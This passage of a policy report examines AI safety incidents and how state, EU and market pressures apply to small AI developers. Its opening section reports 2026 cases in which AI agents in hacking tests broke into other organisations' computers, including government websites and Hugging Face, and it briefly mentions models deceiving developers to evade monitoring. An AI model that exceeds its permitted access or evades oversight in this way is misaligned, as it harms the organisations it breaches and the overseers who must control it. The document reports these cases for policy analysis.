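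All four companies are well funded, so these incidents are strong evidence that money alone doesn't prevent such accidents. They may even have been at greater risk because they could afford more testing. Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* reports that an outside company, Irregular, ran the hacking tests that led to Google's and Meta's incidents. OpenAI's most serious incident involved about 700 agents, which take a lot of computing power to run. A start-up with weaker models, fewer agents and no hacking tests would probably have fewer accidents of this kind, even if it were no more careful.

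A developer behind the frontier might also fail to notice incidents. Anthropic searched 141,000 transcripts of its tests and found three incidents, but the AI agents it used for the search missed a fourth, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Anthropic found the transcripts of the fourth only while preparing records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI has about 50 petabytes of data to review and expects the review to take months, Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, just storing that much data would cost $1 million a month.

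A small developer would have far less data, but also fewer people to read it. Some companies, such as Venice and the developers of open-weight models, have few records of their users' activity.

Even companies that know about an incident don't always report it promptly. Google confirmed its incidents after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them, and Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose that an agent had entered a government health website. OpenAI told ITPro that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The head of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July, told the UN Security Council that similar earlier incidents had not become public, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI уведомява*, a Bulgarian report relaying a BBC story.

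Suppose a poor developer and a rich one each have four incidents in a year. If the poor one has a 10% chance of noticing and reporting each incident, there is a 66% chance that the public hears of none. If the rich one has a 75% chance, it will almost certainly report at least one. These percentages are invented, but they show how two equally careless companies could have very different public records.

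Outsiders can find some of the missing incidents. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the research group Transluce discovered attempts to hack a Canadian government website. The attempts resembled the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, although Transluce couldn't confidently attribute them to the company. Investigators knew what OpenAI's agents tended to do because they had already studied other cases. They would find it harder to trace an attack to a small developer whose agents nobody had examined, and harder still if a customer had altered the model.

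The disclosures therefore can't show whether poorer companies had fewer incidents. For a fair comparison, the same outside team would have to search each company's records and count incidents per thousand hours that agents spent on similar tasks. Developers haven't published the figures needed for this.

Developers behind the frontier may soon face the same problem. One of Anthropic's incidents, in January 2026, involved Claude Opus 4.6. A developer whose models were six or seven months behind in hacking skills would have had a comparable one by about August. It would also have known what had gone wrong at Anthropic, and Irregular has said it will publish advice on running such tests securely. Even a company with four months of cash can afford to check that a test computer is disconnected from the internet. But a company short of money may find it harder to keep paying for daily monitoring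 of its agents after release.

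## What could hold small developers to a standard

A developer that is short of money may still do safety work if a law, a customer or a supplier requires it. Three American states and the European Union now require some safety work from the developers of the largest models. The American laws place most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a cash-strapped developer escapes nearly all of those duties.

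### What the laws require, and of whom

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets thresholds for training compute and revenue. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a frontier model, meaning a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including revenue from affiliates (companies under common control). A small laboratory that belongs to a rich group therefore counts as large, but a start-up in which a cloud company holds a minority stake usually wouldn't.

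The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also use these two thresholds. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but the main duties in the Illinois law begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm thinks the three states have in effect set a national standard, because the leading developers will sell their models in all of them. But the standard may not last. The firm's earlier *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and that California's and New York's could be prime targets.

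Few cash-strapped developers reach the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would cost about $225 million at the prices used earlier for Z.ai's GLM-4.7, which used less than a twentieth of that computing power.

The European Union's AI Act has a lower computing threshold and no revenue threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $22 million at the same prices. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough. The Act calls for simpler ways for small firms to comply but doesn't exempt them.

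The table applies these laws to three invented firms. The leader has $40 billion in annual revenue. The start-up has spent $225 million on a training run of just over 10²⁶ operations and has $60 million in cash and $24 million in annual revenue. The adapter has 15 employees and fine-tunes open-weight models for a few thousand dollars each.

| Requirement | Leader | Start-up | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
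| Basic report on each new frontier model (all three states) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reports of critical safety incidents (all three states) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Published safety framework and risk assessments (all three states) | Yes | No | No |
| Annual outside audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Yes | No | No |
| Fines under the California and New York laws | Yes | No | No |
| Tests and risk reduction (European Union) | Yes | Yes | No, unless it retrains the model heavily |

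The start-up's basic report must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. The start-up could write this without running any safety tests. It must also report critical safety incidents to the authorities, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. But the penalty clauses in California and New York cover only large frontier developers, so neither law sets a fine if the start-up fails to report.

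A start-up's employees have more power over it than regulators do. California forbids any frontier developer to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger, and an employee who sues and wins can recover legal fees. This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so a developer that has cut its safety team has fewer people who can use it.

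The EU's AI Act is much harsher on the same start-up, allowing fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of the start-up's revenue is only $720,000, so the maximum fine is €15 million, roughly a quarter of its cash.

The American fines are small for OpenAI, which takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. California's limit is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each one after that. Illinois has the same limits as New York, according to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft.

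The laws also define a critical safety incident narrowly. An incident counts if it involves a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if someone is hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test for such behaviour and shows a much higher risk of catastrophe. Most of the 2026 cases in which agents entered other organisations' computers probably wouldn't qualify, so a developer of any size could legally say nothing about them.

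Illinois's audits go furthest, and they apply to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. In a version of the bill printed before the governor signed it, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, so a company whose framework demands little could pass easily. xAI's framework, for example, doesn't require any action on a release when the model crosses a danger threshold.

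A fast-growing developer can also stay exempt for a while because the threshold applies to the previous year's revenue. If its revenue rose from $400 million in 2027 to $4 billion in 2028, it would count as small until the end of 2028.

A start-up that adapts a downloaded model escapes all three state laws, even if it removes every safeguard. California counts fine-tuning towards a model's total computing, but a company is a frontier developer only if it used enough computing itself to meet the law's threshold. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's law as excluding companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an adapter generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much computing as the original training did.

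### Whether small firms should be exempt

The usual argument for exemptions is that compliance is a fixed cost, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), the venture investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz argued that badly designed regulation protects large companies from start-ups. California's legislature was sympathetic, and its findings in SB 53 include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

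If the law required the start-up to spend $3 million a year on the basic safety programme priced earlier, its burn would rise from $5 million a month to $5.25 million, and its runway would fall from 12 months to about 11.4. A rule that made it wait two months for test results would use up $10 million. Delay is therefore a much bigger threat to the start-up than the cost of the programme. The state laws don't impose a delay, because a developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model.

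The fixed-cost argument is weakest for a start-up like this one. A company that has just spent $225 million on a training run can find another $3 million, or 1.3% of that, for a full safety programme. The argument is much stronger for the adapter, because the same programme would cost hundreds of times as much as its training runs. Texas's insurance requirement drove many of the smallest drillers out of business, and a full safety programme would probably do the same to most adapters.

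Large companies can also influence the rules. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers amended the bill in response to concerns from Anthropic, among others. The amendments are poor evidence that Anthropic was trying to shut out competitors, since they dealt with matters such as auditors' qualifications and trade secret protection. The law also charges its running costs only to large developers.

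The argument against exemptions is that a model's danger depends on what it can do, and a company's revenue is a poor guide to that. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar argument in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which a California State Assembly committee's analysis described as "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 also exempts small firms from its main duties.

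In line with part of Newsom's point, SB 53's findings state that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose a catastrophic risk in future and may then need another law. The statute requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year, but the reviews are meant to keep those definitions focused on developers at the frontier and on "well-resourced" ones. They are therefore unlikely to extend the main duties to poor developers.

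New York considered a test that would have covered the start-up whatever its revenue. An early version of the bill, on the New York State Senate's website, defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, including at least one that cost more than $5 million. A $225 million run would have met that definition. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the state later replaced a test based on computing with the $500 million revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

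A spending test suits cash-strapped developers better, because a company can spend heavily on training before it has any customers. But it would miss followers that reach the same capability cheaply. If the computing needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a year, which is below the American threshold. Distillation makes it easier for followers to catch up. The early New York bill defined distillation, but the definitions in the amended act don't mention it.

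A law could instead apply to any model that can do certain dangerous things. This would match the danger best but would be hard to enforce, because someone has to test a model to know whether the law covers it. A developer that skipped the tests could honestly say it didn't know whether the law applied. SB 53 directs the state agency to prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can check. Thresholds based on computing power or revenue meet those conditions far better than thresholds based on capability.

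Exempting adapters makes sense if the companies that release open weights have tested them for dangerous uses, including with the safeguards removed. The developer can run those tests once, whereas a hundred adapters would repeat much of the same work. But Alibaba got an F for risk assessment in the AI Safety Index, so adapters can't assume a rich developer has run them.

### Customers who pay for safety

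These laws may still affect companies they don't cover. In *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, another law firm, Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, expects this to happen through vendor diligence, the checks a business makes before it buys from a supplier. A bank that gets safety reports from OpenAI might ask a start-up for one too.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how buyers can make a developer safer. One developer sells a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the model gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses money or reputation, but the developer loses nothing directly.

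The developer moves first and decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each agency over the price, and each agency decides whether to add safety training of its own. Finally, the agencies compete for travellers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*ᵖ)ᵝ

Here *n* is the amount of safety data the developer uses and *k* is the amount the agency adds. The exponent *p* is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general data are less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own. Finally, *a* is what the cost would be with a perfectly trained model, *b* is how much accidents cost the agency, and β is how quickly more data reduce them.

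An agency keeps adding data until the next unit costs more than it saves. This gives it a target for the total, *k* + *n*ᵖ, of

(β*bA* / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where *A* is how strongly the agency's profit depends on its costs, and λ is the price of a unit of safety data. Suppose β is 1, *p* is 0.5, λ is 1 and *b* times *A* is 100. The agency's target is then 10. If the developer uses 36 units of data, they are worth 6 to the agency, which adds 4 of its own. If the developer uses 64 units, they are worth 8, and the agency adds 2. The developer's work replaces some of the agency's but never lowers the total.

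The developer has a reason to do safety training because agencies will pay more for a safer model. But it may still do too little, because it bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. Suppose $1 million of safety training is worth $300,000 to each of ten agencies, or $3 million in all. The developer will do the training if it can capture half of that value ($1.5 million) in higher prices, but not if it can capture only a quarter ($750,000). The agencies would be better off paying for the training together, but each bargains alone.

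Tsoy's model suggests two reasons why developers that are short of cash would do less safety work, though Tsoy doesn't study such developers. A developer that needs a sale this month has weak bargaining power, so it probably captures a smaller share of the benefit. It also tends to have fewer customers to spread the cost across.

Competition between the agencies generally leads each to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a safer agency can take business from its rivals. But fiercer competition can cut their profits so much that total safety falls. An audit that holds the developer to a minimum standard doesn't reduce total safety in the model. A moderate standard can raise the industry's profits when the agencies are paying for some training themselves, but a very strict one may drive the developer out of the market. These results assume perfect enforcement,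 and Tsoy notes that in another model, by Laufer and colleagues (2025), weak safety rules could backfire.

The model covers everyday errors and leaves out catastrophic risks. It also assumes that more safety training never makes the product less useful to the buyer, which is not true for someone who pays Venice for an AI model that rarely refuses. Even if the training did no harm to the product, such a buyer would pay nothing for it unless accidents cost them something. When *b* is zero, the target is zero, however cheap safety data become. Buyers would also pay nothing to prevent harm that falls only on outsiders. A travel agency loses customers if its AI model gives bad advice, but it loses nothing if a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital.

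A developer that gives its weights away can't charge more for a safer model. Tsoy leaves open-weight models to future work, but in Tsoy's framework such a developer would do no safety training beyond the baseline. A bank that downloaded the model would still add its own training to avoid embarrassing errors, though a hacker wouldn't.

Customer pressure will probably work best on developers that sell to businesses. Nous Research may face more of this pressure as it prepares a version of its agent for companies. Even then, buyers are likely to ask about wrong answers and leaked data before they ask about biological weapons.

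### Cloud providers and investors

A cloud company could refuse to rent chips to a developer, or to offer the developer's model to other customers, until it had seen safety results. It would have the most power over a developer that was behind on its bills. Amazon reportedly threatened to cut off Stability AI's servers, but over unpaid invoices, not safety concerns. A cloud company that cut off a customer for poor safety work would lose the rent and perhaps the value of any shares it held in that customer. A rival cloud company might take the same customer without requiring safety results. These conditions would be more effective if the few largest providers all adopted them, though this would also give those companies more power over start-ups that compete with their own models.

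More simply, investors can pay out their money in stages. Suppose a fund agrees to invest $50 million in the start-up but holds back $10 million until an outside tester finishes. That $10 million matches the cost of a two-month delay for testing, so skipping the tests would no longer make the start-up's money last longer.

Broughman and Wansley argue that competition for the best founders has made investors reluctant to supervise them. But investors aren't competing to fund a cash-strapped developer, so they could demand almost anything in return for rescuing it. They might not demand safety tests, since a fund that needs a few huge successes may want the money spent on growth. Insurers, public pension funds and universities, which supply much of venture capital's money, could require venture funds to ask for the tests.

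### Making safety work cheaper

Developers can share the cost of designing tests. Suppose $2 million of the start-up's $3 million safety programme were spent on building tests and the software to run them. If 20 developers split that cost equally, each would pay $100,000, and the start-up's total would fall to $1.1 million. Britain's AI Security Institute already gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, and many benchmarks are public. But public tests become less reliable once their questions leak into training data, and publishing a detailed test of biological weapons skills could help an attacker.

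Free filters are also available, such as Meta's Llama Guard, a model that checks messages for harmful content. Using one spares a small company the cost of building its own, though it still has to pay for the computing to check each message. The adapter could put such a filter on its own website within days, but this wouldn't affect anyone who had downloaded its model's weights.

Government evaluation would help with tests that are too dangerous to publish and too specialised for a small company to design. The speed of the testing matters as much as its price. If a government team could test the start-up's model in two weeks instead of two months, the company would spend about $2.3 million while it waited instead of $10 million. But governments have good reason to test the most capable models first, so a company behind the leaders might wait longest. Governments would also have to test open-weight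 models, which the American government has said its planned voluntary scheme won't cover.

A subsidy could pay for part of the safety work. In Tsoy's formula, if β is 1, halving the price of safety data raises the amount an agency wants by about 41%. Tsoy finds that the money should go to the agencies if they are doing some safety training themselves, and to the developer if they aren't. But a subsidy has no effect on a company with no reason to want safety, such as one whose customers are paying to avoid refusals.

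General help with computing is less well targeted, because a developer can use it to make its model more capable, which could increase the danger, according to some race models. SB 53, for example, sets up a group of 14 experts and representatives to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, if the state provides the money. The group's goals include safe AI and wider access to computing, but the law doesn't reserve any of the cluster for safety tests.

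A government could pay an outside tester directly, so that the developer never handles the money, and require the tester to publish the results. A start-up with a safe model could then show those results to a bank that asks for a safety report. But a developer might turn down the free test if its model is dangerous.
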